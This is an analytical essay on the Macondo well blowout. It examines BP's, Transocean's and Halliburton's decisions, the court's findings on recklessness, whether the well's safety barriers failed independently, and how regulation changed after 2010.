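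During drilling, BP's "management of change" process still required a risk analysis and managers' approval before the team departed from the approved well plan. But it did not cover drilling procedures, so the engineers could rewrite the abandonment procedure several times in the well's last week without triggering a review. After the Deepwater Horizon took over the well in February, BP used the process only three times, for a change of casing size, the decision to stop drilling early and the choice of the long string. BP did not use it for the centralizers or the cement recipe. Nor did BP use it when Bob Kaluza replaced the rig's regular well site leader, although the company's rules required it.

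BP had known since at least 2008, from an internal review, that engineers and supervisors in the Gulf did not fully understand the major hazards and were missing the signals that precede accidents. BP introduced stronger procedures in 2010, but they were not in place at Macondo. BP also never investigated why the crew took half an hour to detect the March kick, according to Oil and Gas Journal's *Report cites decisions, multiple causes for Macondo well blowout, oil spill* (2011), a summary of the federal Joint Investigation Team's findings.

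The National Commission found that the regulator, the MMS, like BP, concentrated on the initial design and paid much less attention to later changes. An MMS official approved BP's unusually deep upper plug in less than 90 minutes.

At the start of April, BP reorganised the team so that engineers and operations staff reported to different managers. The lowest-ranking manager over both groups was now Pat O'Bryan, who ran drilling for the whole Gulf. On 17 April Guide told Sims, by then his boss, that the well site leaders had had enough of last-minute changes and felt they were "flying by the seat of [their] pants". Sims replied that the problems would have been worked out before they reached the rig "if we had more time to plan this casing job". He later said he had taken the complaint for temporary frustration, and Guide's other e-mails that day support his account.

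This exchange is some of the best evidence that haste damaged the work, because both men wrote it before anyone knew the well would blow out. But the Chief Counsel's team saw no reason BP could not have paused the rig while the planners caught up. A one-day pause would have cost about $1 million, or 0.7% of what BP had already spent on the well.

### Nine decisions that raised the risk

The National Commission and its Chief Counsel both published a list of nine decisions that increased the risk of a blowout. They judged that each decision had a less risky alternative available. The last column here sorts the decisions by barrier, which the investigators did not do.

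| Decision | Did it save time? | Who made it | What it affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not waiting for more centralizers of the preferred design | Yes | BP onshore | Cement |
| Not waiting for the foam test results or redesigning the cement | Yes | Halliburton, and perhaps BP, onshore | Cement |
| Not running a cement evaluation log | Yes | BP onshore | Check on the cement |
| Using leftover lost circulation material as spacer to avoid disposal problems | Yes | BP onshore | Pressure test |
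| Removing mud from the riser before setting the upper plug | Unclear | BP onshore | Backup for the cement |
| Setting the upper plug 3,000 feet below the seabed, in seawater | Unclear | BP onshore, with MMS approval | Backup for the cement |
| Not installing additional physical barriers during abandonment | Yes | BP onshore | Backup for the cement |
| Not investigating further after the unexplained pressure test results | Yes | BP, and perhaps Transocean, on the rig | Pressure test |
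| Bypassing the mud tanks and doing other jobs during displacement | Yes | Transocean, and perhaps BP, on the rig | Monitoring |

Seven of the nine decisions saved time, and BP's onshore team made six of the nine. None concerned the blowout preventer.

The Chief Counsel's team called it "a reasonable inference" that the overruns had influenced decisions, consciously or unconsciously. The National Commission was more cautious, writing that the decisions had saved time "whether purposeful or not" and that it could not say whether anyone had knowingly taken a greater risk to save money.

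One well site leader said he knew the well was running late and its cost was a concern. But he and almost all the other witnesses denied feeling more pressure to hurry than usual. Their employers faced enormous claims, which is a reason for some scepticism. The witnesses may still have been sincere, since people who have spent years on rigs where every hour matters might not feel that as pressure.

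The list is weaker evidence of motive than it first appears, because most precautions on a rig take time. Most decisions to skip one will therefore save time, whether the reason is money, habit or engineering judgement. The investigators also worked backwards from the blowout to the choices that had made it more likely, so their list leaves out the times when BP accepted delay or gave up potential profit to protect the well. In early April, for example, BP spent five days repairing cracked rock. It then abandoned its deeper targets because drilling further had become what the coordinator of its geological work called "a well integrity and safety issue".

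A better test would compare Macondo with similar wells that were on schedule, to see whether their teams skipped the same steps less often. The list does not include this comparison.

The small sum involved also makes a deliberate plan to rescue the budget unlikely. Guide estimated that fitting the extra centralizers would have taken ten hours, which comes to about $420,000 at $1 million a day, or less than 1% of the overspend. If cost influenced the decision not to fit them, it probably did so through the habit of counting every hour.

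### What the federal court decided

In September 2014 the District Court found that BP had been reckless. The finding raised the maximum penalty under the Clean Water Act from $1,100 to $4,300 a barrel, because the higher limit applied to spills caused by gross negligence or wilful misconduct. BP argued that gross negligence required actual awareness of the danger, while the government argued that an extreme departure from ordinary care was enough. Judge Carl Barbier preferred the government's definition but held that BP's conduct met both.

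His main ground was the negative pressure test, especially the telephone call at 8:52 p.m. between Don Vidrine, the well site leader, and Mark Hafle, BP's senior drilling engineer. The Chief Counsel's team had found no sign that Hafle questioned the result. But the court, relying on notes taken by BP's investigators, found that Hafle told Vidrine the test could not be a success with pressure on the drill pipe and none on the kill line. The call ended about 36 minutes before oil and gas passed the blowout preventer. Neither man ordered a new test, and at 9:14 Vidrine had the pumps restarted.

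The judge considered both men reckless, but he did not find that either had acted to save money. He addressed motive in his second, alternative ground, that eight negligent acts by BP together amounted to recklessness. He called three of them "profit-driven": drilling the last 100 feet of the well, skipping the cement log and using the leftover spacer. The other five included misreading the pressure test and allowing other jobs during displacement.

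The Commission's list does not include the drilling of the last 100 feet. BP had already reached its main oil sands but wanted to drill through them so it could survey them and prepare the well for production. The coordinator of its geological work wrote that this would leave "minimal, if any, drilling margin" between the pressure of the mud and the strength of the rock. An expert for the government called the extra drilling one of the most dangerous things he had seen in 20 years. BP's expert answered that the drilling had ended without disaster, days before the blowout. The judge agreed with the government, reasoning that the weakened hole filled with debris, which damaged the casing and sent the cement to the wrong place. That reasoning depends on the disputed theory that the casing split.

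The court assigned 67% of the fault to BP, 30% to Transocean and 3% to Halliburton. BP's share was largest partly because it had days or weeks to consider its choices, while Transocean's crew had to respond to the kick in minutes. Halliburton's share was small because the judge did not think its unstable cement had caused the blowout, although he called its conduct over the cement "egregious".

The judge found that BP had a system for preventing major accidents and that the evidence did not show it was defective or a cause of the blowout. He also found that the reckless conduct did not come from corporate policy, which spared BP punitive damages under the regional appeals court's rules. These findings are hard to reconcile with the Chief Counsel's conclusion that poor management lay behind every technical failure. However, the judge was deciding what the plaintiffs had proved, and his short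 finding on BP's safety system does not discuss the lack of peer review during drilling, on which the Chief Counsel's evidence is more detailed.

BP appealed but settled with the federal government and five Gulf states in 2015, before the appeals court had ruled on gross negligence. In April 2016 Judge Barbier approved the settlement, which included a Clean Water Act penalty of $5.5 billion. No higher court reviewed his findings on recklessness or profit.

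### Cost pressure and the cement

Most of the choices that made the cement job delicate had an engineering reason, which was to avoid cracking the rock again. Lost mud was also expensive, so caution about the rock and concern about money led to the same choices, and the evidence cannot separate the two motives. The court found that cost was one of several factors in the choice of the long string, which BP's engineers had debated thoroughly.

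Guide's objections to the extra centralizers were partly about engineering and partly about time. He told the Chief Counsel's team that he had at one point suggested waiting for better ones, but that leaving the hole open longer carried its own risk. The team accepted that there was some risk, but pointed out that BP had already left the hole open for several days to survey it, and that nobody had systematically compared the risks of waiting with those of going ahead.

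The cement log is a stronger example of cost pressure. BP's internal guidance favoured running one, and the people and equipment were already on the rig. The court inferred from this that BP skipped the log mainly to save time and money. In BP's defence, skipping the log at this stage was common practice and followed the rule the team had set on 15 April. But the team set that rule before the trouble with the float valves, and BP did not reconsider afterwards.

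There is less evidence that money explains Halliburton's late foam tests. Halliburton would have earned more by selling BP new cement, and the court found that the company had no financial incentive to reuse the old batch, although BP did. Halliburton withheld its management documents from the Chief Counsel's team, so little is known about the pressures on its staff.

BP's plan for the upper plug also had an engineering purpose. BP wanted to install a lockdown sleeve, which holds the casing to the wellhead, as the final step because later work might damage the sleeve. Setting it took 100,000 pounds of force. BP planned to get this from the weight of 3,000 feet of drill pipe hanging below the sleeve, so the plug had to be at least that deep. But Merrick Kelley, who was in charge of these sleeves for BP in the Gulf, told the National Commission that he had recommended heavier pipe and a plug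 only about 1,300 feet below the seabed. The crew could then have left more mud in the well, and the pressure at the bottom would have fallen by about 1,790 psi (0.052 × 5.4 × 6,367) instead of 2,350 psi. It is unclear whether BP's plan saved any time, and it may simply have been a poor plan that nobody reviewed.

### Cost pressure and the crew's judgement

The use of leftover spacer is the clearest case of a decision made to save money. The court found no operational reason for using it and thought it had probably clogged the kill line. If so, a decision that saved a small amount of money directly compromised the pressure test.

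It is less plausible that the crew misread the test because they were in a hurry. They spent about three hours on it, and the court found that they took it seriously. BP's rushed planning may have hurt them indirectly by giving them late and vague instructions. But the companies had no standard procedure for such tests on any well, so delays at Macondo cannot be the whole explanation.

During displacement, the crew saved time by doing several jobs at once, which made the flow from the well harder to detect. Transocean had no obvious direct reason to rush, since BP paid it by the day. But it had reason to please BP, the customer for all but one of the about 50 wells the Deepwater Horizon had drilled before Macondo. Professional pride may also have played a part. Steve Lewis, who testified at a Commission hearing, said that "drillers drill against each other" to be the fastest.

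However, time pressure does not explain the crew's most serious mistake, which was failing to check for flow after they stopped the pumps at 9:30 p.m. They stopped because the pressures looked wrong, so they had already accepted a delay, and a flow check would have added very little to it.

### Transocean's reasons to postpone repairs

Most of the problems with the blowout preventer were older than the well, so Macondo's budget cannot explain them. Some of the preventer's main parts had last been certified in 2000, although federal rules required a full inspection every three to five years. Transocean believed that watching for signs of wear worked better than taking the equipment apart on a schedule. According to the court, Transocean rebuilt and installed the miswired valve in the yellow pod more recently, in February 2010, after work on the well had begun but before the setbacks of March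 and April.

On 12 February Cameron, the preventer's manufacturer, warned Transocean that the batteries in a spare pod had run down in less than a year. A week later, a supervisor on the rig tried to check the blue pod's battery but could not while the preventer was on the well. On 24 February a Transocean manager learned that nobody had changed the blue pod's batteries since November 2007, although company policy was to replace them every year. The court found no evidence that Transocean did anything more to find out how much charge was left.

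Replacing the battery at that point would have interrupted drilling, because a 2003 modification meant crews could work on the pods only by bringing the top section of the preventer up to the rig. The contract required BP to pay for no more than 24 hours a month of certain equipment repairs. If that limit applied, each further day would have cost Transocean up to $533,495 in lost income. Transocean also compared its rigs partly by how long their equipment was out of service.

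These were reasons to postpone repairs, but the Chief Counsel's team could not tell whether they affected any decision. Some of the crew complained that drilling took priority over maintenance. The rig had never been in dry dock in its nine years of service. Guide said this was because Transocean insisted on being paid its daily rate during repairs. Daun Winslow of Transocean testified that the company would have made any necessary repair regardless of cost.

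BP's audit of the rig in September 2009 is similarly ambiguous. It found 390 overdue maintenance jobs, though faulty software had probably inflated the number. The rig went back to work five days after the audit ended, but by the end of March 2010 the two companies had dealt with 63 of the 70 recommendations they were tracking.

How much this maintenance mattered depends on when the blind shear ram closed, which is disputed. Unlike the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the court concluded that the two faulty pods kept the ram open on 20 April and that the ram would otherwise have sealed the well.

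Cost is a poor explanation for some of the missed checks. In the court's view, a voltage test before the blowout preventer went down to the seabed would have revealed the weak battery. Neither that test nor the standard test of the rebuilt valve would have stopped the rig for days, and there is no evidence that Transocean did either.

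## Were the barriers ever independent?

Cost and schedule pressure can explain only some of the failures at Macondo, so it remains unclear why so many barriers failed on one well within about a day. BP's investigators drew the barriers as a row of slices whose holes had lined up. The National Commission's Chief Counsel rejected coincidence as an explanation and thought the failures had a common origin. An extra barrier makes a disaster many times less likely if barriers fail for unrelated reasons, but it may help much less if they tend to fail together.

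### What independence means

Two barriers are independent if the failure of one does not change the probability that the other fails. With a vertical bar for "given that", the definition is:

P(B fails | A fails) = P(B fails)

When barriers fail independently, the probability that two both fail is the product of their separate probabilities. If each barrier fails one time in ten, two will fail together one time in 100, and four one time in 10,000. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins gave this as the reason for defence in depth in *The Failure of Monitoring Prior to Blowout* (2011), a working paper for the U.S. Chemical Safety Board. He wrote that no single defence is perfectly reliable, but the probability that several fail at once is "almost infinitesimally small".

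Barriers can be separate without being independent. The cement and the pressure test at Macondo shared no parts, and different people carried them out, but they were still dependent if a well with bad cement was also more likely to have a botched test.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose that each of a well's four barriers fails 10% of the time on average. If they are independent, all four fail on one well in 10,000. Now suppose that one well in ten is rushed, and that each barrier fails 55% of the time on a rushed well and 5% of the time on any other. The average is still 10% (0.1 × 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.05). But the probability that all four fail is now:

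0.1 × 0.55⁴ + 0.9 × 0.05⁴ = 0.0092

That is about one well in 109. Someone who studied the barriers one at a time would find the same 10% failure rate in both cases and would underestimate the risk of a blowout by a factor of about 90.

In this example, no barrier affects another. The barriers fail independently among rushed wells, and also among unrushed ones. Across all wells, however, their failures are dependent, because one failure is evidence that the well was rushed, and the next barrier is also weak on a rushed well.

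| Barriers that have already failed | Chance that the well is a rushed one | Chance that the next barrier fails |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| One | 55% | 33% |
| Two | 93% | 52% |
| Three | 99% | 55% |

Four barriers are still safer than one. In the example, a single barrier would fail to stop a blowout on one well in ten, compared with one in 109 for all four. Even on a rushed well, all four fail only about 9% of the time, while a single barrier fails 55% of the time. But the fourth barrier adds less protection than it appears to. It cuts the overall risk by 45%, whereas an independent one would cut it by 90%.

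### Four links between the barriers

In the invented example, the barriers have one kind of link, a shared decision pressure, where the same concern about time or money leads people to weaken several of them. The District Court found that, to save money at Macondo, BP skipped the cement log and used the leftover spacer that probably spoiled the pressure test. Hopkins notes that BP had told its drilling and completions group to cut costs by 7%, so some of the pressure came from outside the Macondo project.

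Barriers can also be linked by belief, because people who think one barrier has held take less trouble over the next. Ross Skidmore, a BP subsea supervisor with more than 30 years in the industry, admitted that after the final cement job people tend to think "everything is going to be okay" and turn to the next job. On 20 April the crew accepted the pressure test and then did several other jobs while replacing the mud with seawater. When they began emptying a small tank into the returning flow at about 8:30 p.m., an alarm warned Joseph Keith, the mudlogger, of excess flow. He called the drillers, who told him the reason. Keith knew he had the right to stop the job, but he saw no imminent danger and did not consider doing so.

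Some of the barrier failures were physically linked. The crew noticed the kick so late that the fast flow probably wore away the annular preventer's rubber before it could seal. The failure of the monitoring therefore weakened the blowout preventer. A barrier that works can also disable another. If the Chemical Safety Board is right, the pipe rams did this when they sealed the well, which buckled the drill pipe.

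Shared maintenance or testing can leave faults in parts that are meant to back each other up. The Chemical Safety Board (CSB) found wiring faults in both control pods. These faults had gone unnoticed, although existing tests would have exposed them.

Engineers often estimate this sort of risk with the beta-factor model. It divides each part's failures into a fraction β, which come from a common cause that disables all the parts together, and the remainder, which are independent. If each of two parts fails with probability Q, then:

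P(both fail) ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each pod fails with probability 0.01 and that 10% of its failures have a common cause. Both pods then fail with probability 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 0.0011, which is about 11 times the probability of 0.0001 if they were independent. Adding a third pod would hardly help if the same cause could disable it too, because the probability of losing all three would still be about 0.0010.

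The model fits the Deepwater Horizon's pods only loosely. The pods had different wiring faults, neither of which caused the other, and the common factor was that nobody had found them.

### Hopkins's falling dominoes

In his book *Disastrous Decisions* (2012), Hopkins used the link through belief to explain the whole accident. Kerry Wonka's film *Falling dominos of Macondo* presents the same argument, that the barriers were not "operationally independent" and fell like dominoes.

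Howard Duhon, an engineer who reviewed the book in JPT's *Group Decision Making*, traced the sequence of decisions. The well's designers had made the cement hard to place, but they regarded a bad cement job as an economic risk. They expected a later check to find any fault, which BP would then pay to repair. When as much mud came back as had gone down, they declared the job a success and decided the cement log was unnecessary. The men running the pressure test therefore believed the cement was good, and when the test failed, they looked for an explanation consistent with that belief. Once they had accepted the test, they had even less reason to watch the well closely.

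Dalzell, in *Commentary on the book by Andrew Hopkins*, extends the sequence to the crew's decision to send the flow to the mud gas separator, which was suitable only for small amounts of gas. This extension is more doubtful because the valves were apparently already set for the separator, and the crew had very little time to change them.

People had a reason to do less to secure one barrier when they were counting on another. The engineers accepted a delicate cement job partly because a pressure test would follow, and the men running the test trusted the cement. The National Commission's Chief Counsel described a similar habit at BP, where a cement log could look unnecessary when a pressure test was coming, and an extra plug could look inefficient when there was already cement at the bottom.

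Better communication could have interrupted the sequence. BP's onshore team knew how delicate the cement job had been but, according to the Chief Counsel's team, did not stress to the people running the test or to those watching for kicks the risks it posed. The onshore team could easily have told them that this cement was more likely than usual to fail, but they heard instead that the job had gone well.

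This kind of dependence also requires the first failure to stay hidden, because a failure that people recognize can make the next barrier stronger. BP had planned to run the cement log if the job showed signs of lost mud, so a visible problem would have led to more checking. The kick on 8 March likewise made the team more careful for a while.

Hopkins himself has explained why dominoes are usually a poor model of accidents. In *Leveson and Dekker on Reason* (2023), he defends the psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, in which an accident happens only when the holes in several defences line up. The first domino to fall is enough to bring down the rest, whereas in Reason's model each failure is necessary for the accident but none is enough on its own. If one barrier fails, the next will normally hold. In a footnote, Hopkins makes an exception for barriers that are "entirely inter-dependent",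 and gives his own chapter on Macondo as an example.

On 20 April, the belief that the well was safe made a mistake more likely at each step, but a different decision was still possible. Don Vidrine, BP's well site leader, was uneasy about the first test results and insisted on another test. The group spent about three hours on the question. At 9:30 p.m. the drillers stopped the pumps because the pressures looked wrong. The barriers were still dependent, because dependence requires only that one failure change the probability of another.

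### The Norwegian re-analysis

Hopkins's account concentrates on what people believed on the rig and in BP's offices. In *Safety barriers* (2014), Størseth, Hauge and Tinmannsvik of the Norwegian institute SINTEF reinterpreted his evidence on the cement, the pressure test and the monitoring. They asked how decisions made much earlier, or much further up the organisation, had affected several barriers.

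They argue that organisational influences can change form, spread from barrier to barrier and act over long distances. The judgement that the cement job had succeeded, for example, became an assumption behind the next test. A longer chain began when the document authorising the well design singled out the loss of mud into the rock as the danger. The engineers then judged the finished cement job by whether they had lost mud, although Hopkins identified at least three other ways for the cement to fail: the foam could be unstable, channels of mud could remain in it, or mud could contaminate it.

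The approval process did little to guard against this narrow view. Many people signed such documents, but the signers had often worked on the plan themselves. The long list of signatures made the review look thorough but left nobody clearly responsible for it.

Størseth and colleagues describe the result as risk transfer, in which each group left some of its risk for the next barrier to deal with. They also think that group psychology helped the original assumptions persist, because people looked for evidence that confirmed what they believed, explained away warnings and gave in to pressure to agree. They conclude that there was a "total lack of barrier independence".

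The researchers suggest recording indirect influences as conditions that may affect several barriers at once. This is useful because engineers usually list only what directly makes a barrier work. Such a list would leave out an approval document written weeks earlier, even if it narrowed everyone's view of what could go wrong.

But the study contains no new evidence about Macondo. It largely accepts Hopkins's psychological explanations, although several of the men involved had died. It also leaves out the blowout preventer, the barrier whose faults had least to do with the cement. The word "total" therefore goes beyond what the researchers examined.

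### Coincidence or common cause?

BP's *Deepwater Horizon Accident Investigation Report* divided the defences more finely, into eight barriers: the cement around the casing, the barriers in the shoe track, the pressure test, the monitoring, the crew's response to the kick, the handling of the gas on the rig, the fire and gas system, and the blowout preventer's emergency functions. BP's diagram shows each as a block with a hole in it. The investigators found no "single action or inaction" that caused the accident.

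BP's investigators called the failures "interlinked", and several of their technical findings describe physical links. They thought that nitrogen escaping from the foamed cement might also have contaminated the cement in the shoe track, in which case one fault would have defeated two of the eight barriers. They also concluded that the explosions and fire had very likely disabled the emergency disconnect.

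BP's account mostly doesn't explain why so many people made mistakes on the same well. The investigators concentrated on what had failed and the immediate reasons, and left BP to consider further work on "potential systemic issues". An investigation that examines the barriers one at a time will tend to find a separate cause for each, and BP, which had planned the well, had an interest in that result.

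The Chief Counsel's team traced every technical failure to poor management, including weak leadership, poor communication, late procedures, inadequate training and a failure to analyse risk. It wrote that the disaster was not a "coincidental alignment of disparate technical failures". This account better explains how BP's planning affected several barriers. For example, BP did not require peer review by an outside team during drilling, so nobody had to consider how the cement job, the spacer and the order in which the crew would seal the well might affect one another.

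"Management" is a broad cause, however. BP's late instructions, Halliburton's poor supervision of its cement tests and Transocean's weak emergency training were all management failures, but they happened in three companies, and correcting one would not have corrected the others. A common-cause failure, in the strict sense, requires a single condition that weakens at least two barriers. The missing review at BP meets that standard, but it has no obvious connection with the wiring faults in Transocean's control pods. The Chief Counsel's team also finished its work before the forensic examination of the blowout preventer was complete, so it could not test its explanation against those faults.

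### Why separate companies did not mean separate judgement

In principle, dividing the work among BP, Transocean and Halliburton offered some protection. One company's staff might have caught another's mistake, provided they judged the work independently. A reviewer who always accepts another's opinion will catch none of the other's mistakes.

Contractors often deferred to BP. A technician from Weatherford, which supplied the centralizers, described the attitude as "Third party, we do what the company man requests". Halliburton's engineer, Jesse Gagliano, did say that too few centralizers could leave channels in the cement, though he did not expect a well control problem. A Halliburton technician on the rig also briefly suggested circulating the mud more fully. But Halliburton did not object to the small volume of cement, the slow pumping or the lack of a cement log. When investigators asked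 why, Gagliano said this was not Halliburton's role and that he "was never asked".

BP said after the blowout that it had relied on Halliburton's expertise, and both companies had legal reasons to describe the relationship this way. But BP had trusted Gagliano so little that it had asked Halliburton to replace him, and BP's engineers still did not review his work in detail.

BP did not make full use of its own specialists either. An in-house cement expert had helped redesign the job, but nobody on BP's wells team consulted him after 14 April, and he saw no laboratory results for the cement until after the blowout. John Guide, who led the team, mistakenly believed that the expert had vetted the plan, and was relying on that check.

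During the pressure test, BP's well site leaders had the authority to reject the result, but they apparently deferred to Jason Anderson, the Transocean toolpusher, who proposed the bladder effect. Anderson was an experienced driller, but according to the Chief Counsel's team he had no more training in running such a test than they did. In Hopkins's account, as Størseth and colleagues relate it, the drillers were a close group who teased people for asking ignorant questions, which made independent judgement "virtually impossible" for the BP men. But one of those men, Vidrine, demanded another test, which suggests that independent judgement was difficult but not impossible.

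Anderson and Dewey Revette, the driller, had to interpret the strange pressures at 9:30 p.m. Both had apparently supported the bladder-effect explanation a few hours earlier. If they misunderstood how pressure was reaching the drill pipe, the same mistake could have affected both the test and the monitoring. They did not call the well site leaders, so nobody from BP could question their interpretation the second time.

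BP had also reorganised its staff at the start of April. Until then, Guide, who represented operations, and David Sims, who led the engineers, both reported to the same wells manager, Ian Little. The reorganisation put engineering and operations under separate managers. BP promoted Sims, who became Guide's boss. Gregg Walz, who had not worked on Macondo before March, took over the engineers and reported to a new engineering manager, John Sprague.

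Such a separation can make an organisation safer. In his review of Hopkins's book for JPT, Duhon says one cause of the accident was that BP's engineers answered to the managers of commercial projects instead of to technical leaders. Engineers with their own chain of command should find it easier to oppose a decision that saves time on the rig. The reorganisation moved BP in that direction. The Chief Counsel's team took no position on whether the new structure was better.

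BP changed its management structure in the middle of a difficult well without making clear who could decide what. On 17 April Guide asked Sims, "What is my authority?", and wrote that he no longer knew what he could and could not do. Sims replied that he didn't think anything had changed, and that he or Sprague would step in if Guide and Walz disagreed about engineering. Guide later said this was what worried him. After the blowout Mark Hafle, BP's senior drilling engineer, told BP's investigators that he had no idea who was accountable for compliance with the company's drilling safety standards. Sims told them it was more like "we are all accountable".

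The reorganisation also slowed decisions. Sims said that Walz may have taken longer than usual because he was still learning the job, and Guide said decisions had been easier and faster under the old structure. But some of the tension predated the reorganisation. In March, while the team was dealing with the kick, Sims told Guide, "We cannot fight about every decision". The new structure did not give the engineers an effective veto either. They had arranged for a helicopter to take more centralizers to the rig, but Guide decided not to use them.

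### How strong was the dependence?

The barriers were almost certainly never independent in the strict sense, which would require the failure of one to leave the probability of every other failure unchanged. Barriers on the same rig rarely meet that standard, because they share a crew, an employer and the weather. It is therefore more informative to ask how strongly the failures were linked than whether they were linked at all.

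The evidence that the barriers were not independent is strongest for the cement, the pressure test and the monitoring. One onshore team planned the cement job and the test, one favourable verdict influenced the work that followed, and some of the same men interpreted the test and watched for kicks. The evidence is weaker for the blowout preventer, whose wiring faults did not come from the cement job or the test. The monitoring affected it mainly through the speed of the flow, and some of the other links were also physical. Better management could have made the crew respond sooner, but it could not have changed how a pressurised pipe behaves.

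The rock was also a common cause. The National Academies found that the well was hard to seal because the layers of rock at the bottom had different pressures and strengths, and that BP's approach "led to multiple potential failure mechanisms". Even if the well had been on time and under budget, BP would have faced the same rock and much the same limits on the cement job.

BP paid for the Deepwater Horizon by the day on other wells too, and similar pressure there usually did not end in a blowout. According to BP's *Deepwater Horizon Accident Investigation Report*, the rig had drilled about 30 wells for the company in nine years, though other accounts give a figure nearer 50. If all 30 had been as dangerous as a rushed well in the invented example, the chance of completing them without a blowout would have been about 6%. The rig's record is evidence that ordinary cost pressure did not often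 defeat all the barriers.

The same record of 30 wells without a blowout is too short to show whether there was a less common problem. If only one well in ten had been rushed, as in the full example, the chance of that record would have been about 76%, compared with 99.7% if the barriers were independent.

BP's comparison with other companies' wells has a similar weakness. To defend its long string of casing, BP said that 57% of the wells in the area had used one. A critic in OEDigital's *Macondo the unfolding aftermath* objected that people had also considered the Comet airliner safe until its design proved unsafe. The figure shows that a long string does not normally lead to a blowout, but not how much margin those wells had or what would have happened if another barrier had failed.

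We cannot tell from a single accident whether the barriers tended to fail together or were each unreliable. In the invented example, where each barrier fails 10% of the time, correlation makes a blowout about 90 times as likely as it would be if the barriers were independent. But four independent barriers that each failed 31% of the time would also all fail on about one well in 109.

There is some evidence that the barriers were simply bad. The industry had no standard procedure for the pressure test on any well. One of the rig's flow meters was a paddle that swung in the outgoing fluid and gave only a rough estimate of the rate. Hopkins quotes a Transocean employee saying that "pumping to the boat was just something the rig did", although it limited the mudloggers' ability to monitor the well. The crew pumped to the boat for nearly four hours that afternoon, before accepting the pressure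 test. If they monitored every well this loosely, the favourable test result may have made little difference to how closely they watched this one.

Investigations of disasters cannot show how often one barrier fails while the others hold, because they start with cases in which everything failed. Near misses provide some of the missing cases. In the North Sea incident and on the Deepwater Horizon on 8 March, the crews noticed kicks late but still shut in the wells. Both cases suggest that late detection did not always defeat a blowout preventer. To measure how much the failure of one barrier raised the chance that the next would fail, researchers would need records from many wells showing which barriers failed and whether the next one held.

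## Did the reforms after 2010 make offshore barriers more independent?

Before the blowout, the offshore regulator, the Minerals Management Service (MMS), was not a fully independent check on an operator in a hurry. It leased tracts of seabed, approved wells, inspected rigs and collected the government's share of the proceeds, one of the largest sources of federal income apart from taxes. Stricter oversight could slow drilling and so delay that revenue.

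There is little direct evidence that revenue influenced any decision about Macondo, and the agency's lack of staff may have mattered more. A departmental review in 2010 counted 55 inspectors for about 3,000 offshore facilities in the Gulf. One engineer reviewed several hundred drilling permits a year, or at least one every working day, so he could hardly have examined how BP's changes to the well affected one another. He also had little to enforce, because the rules did not require a negative pressure test and, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, did not specify how many physical barriers a well needed during drilling or abandonment.

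### What each reform could change

The Interior Department moved the MMS's revenue collection to a separate office in 2010 and split the rest of the agency into two bureaus in October 2011. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM) took over leasing and environmental reviews, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) took over safety rules and inspections. The department also issued new rules for operators. The table lists the main reforms with the links between barriers that each could weaken, although the regulators did not describe the reforms in these terms.

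| Reform | Link it could weaken | What could still link the barriers |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the regulator | The regulator's and operator's shared interest in more drilling | Both bureaus answered to the same Interior Secretary |
| Safety management systems | Hazards that nobody considers together | The operator analyses its own hazards |
| Two independent barriers during completion and abandonment | Reliance on a single seal | One team may plan both |
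| Compulsory negative pressure test | A false belief that the cement has held | The crew still has to interpret unclear readings |
| Third-party checks of the blowout preventer | Faults that the owner's maintenance misses | The operator hires the checker |
| Monitoring from shore | Mistakes shared by everyone on the rig | People on shore may have heard the same good news |

The two-barrier rule most directly addresses BP's plan for leaving the well. Operators now need at least two independent barriers during completion and abandonment, and during completion one of them must be mechanical. If the regulator had refused to count Macondo's open blowout preventer as one of the two, BP would have had to set another plug before removing the mud. But a permit reviewer can check only that two seals are physically separate, and cannot tell from the application whether a rushed team designed both.

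Since October 2010, federal rules have also required a negative pressure test on wells with a blowout preventer on the seabed. The operator must submit the procedure and the criteria for passing in advance, and must immediately investigate any pressure build-up or flow. The men on the Deepwater Horizon had no such criteria when they accepted a reading of 1,400 psi. If a crew has agreed beforehand what counts as a failure, its confidence in the cement is less likely to determine how it interprets the test.

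Monitoring from shore gives a second group of people a chance to notice a kick. Nobody in Houston was using the Deepwater Horizon's data for this purpose. But even a dedicated team would add less protection if it had just heard that the well had passed its test.

The broadest reform requires each operator to run a Safety and Environmental Management System (SEMS), a set of procedures for finding and controlling hazards. Before the accident, only production facilities needed a hazard analysis, but the SEMS rule extended this requirement to all of an operator's offshore structures. A good hazard analysis might have supplied the joint analysis that BP's plans for Macondo lacked. The Chemical Safety Board objected that the rule set no level to which operators had to reduce risk, so a company could do a poor analysis and still comply.

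The Board had seen this happen at two refineries under similar rules. At Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, staff worked through a checklist for safer design, but none of their recommendations dealt with the known hazard that ruptured a pipe in August 2012. About 15,000 people sought medical treatment. At Tesoro's refinery in Anacortes, Washington, reviewers listed general safeguards without assessing whether they worked. A heat exchanger burst there in April 2010 and killed seven workers.

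BSEE also collected figures on injuries, illnesses and spills to judge whether the management systems were working. This method had the same weakness as BP's safety metrics before the blowout. The SEMS rule still relied on an older edition of its industry guidance, and BSEE (2025) planned to adopt the 2019 edition and revise the audit requirements.

### A test that the old faults could pass

After the accident, the regulator required rigs like the Deepwater Horizon to have a deadman system. Crews had to test the system on the rig and again after installing the blowout preventer on the well, but the regulator did not specify how. The American Petroleum Institute, a trade association that also writes technical standards, recommended testing the system by cutting the electrical power and hydraulic supply to the whole preventer. BP used this kind of test on the rig that drilled the relief well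 at Macondo.

In 2014 the Chemical Safety Board warned that a blowout preventer with the Deepwater Horizon's wiring faults could still pass such a test if its batteries were charged, because one working computer out of four is enough to close the ram.

The test can miss most faults. Suppose each of a preventer's four computers has a 10% chance of being faulty, independently of the others. About 34% of preventers will contain at least one faulty computer (1 − 0.9⁴), but only one in 10,000 will fail the test (0.1⁴), because all four computers have to be faulty. A crew could find the other faults by testing the computers separately, as the manufacturer's factory procedure did.

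The Board had found a similar problem after the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery. Technicians there tested a critical alarm by pushing up its float with a metal rod, which hid a defect in the float. The manufacturer recommended raising the liquid level instead, which would have tested whether the float rose with it.

The Board also pointed out that the rules still did not require crews to test the high-pressure function that closes the blind shear ram in an emergency. These criticisms predate BSEE's 2016 rule, so they do not prove that today's tests have the same weakness. They do identify a risk in relying on industry standards. Such standards draw on expertise that a small regulator may lack, but if one contains a poor test, many companies will miss the same faults.

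### How Britain, Norway and Australia check barriers

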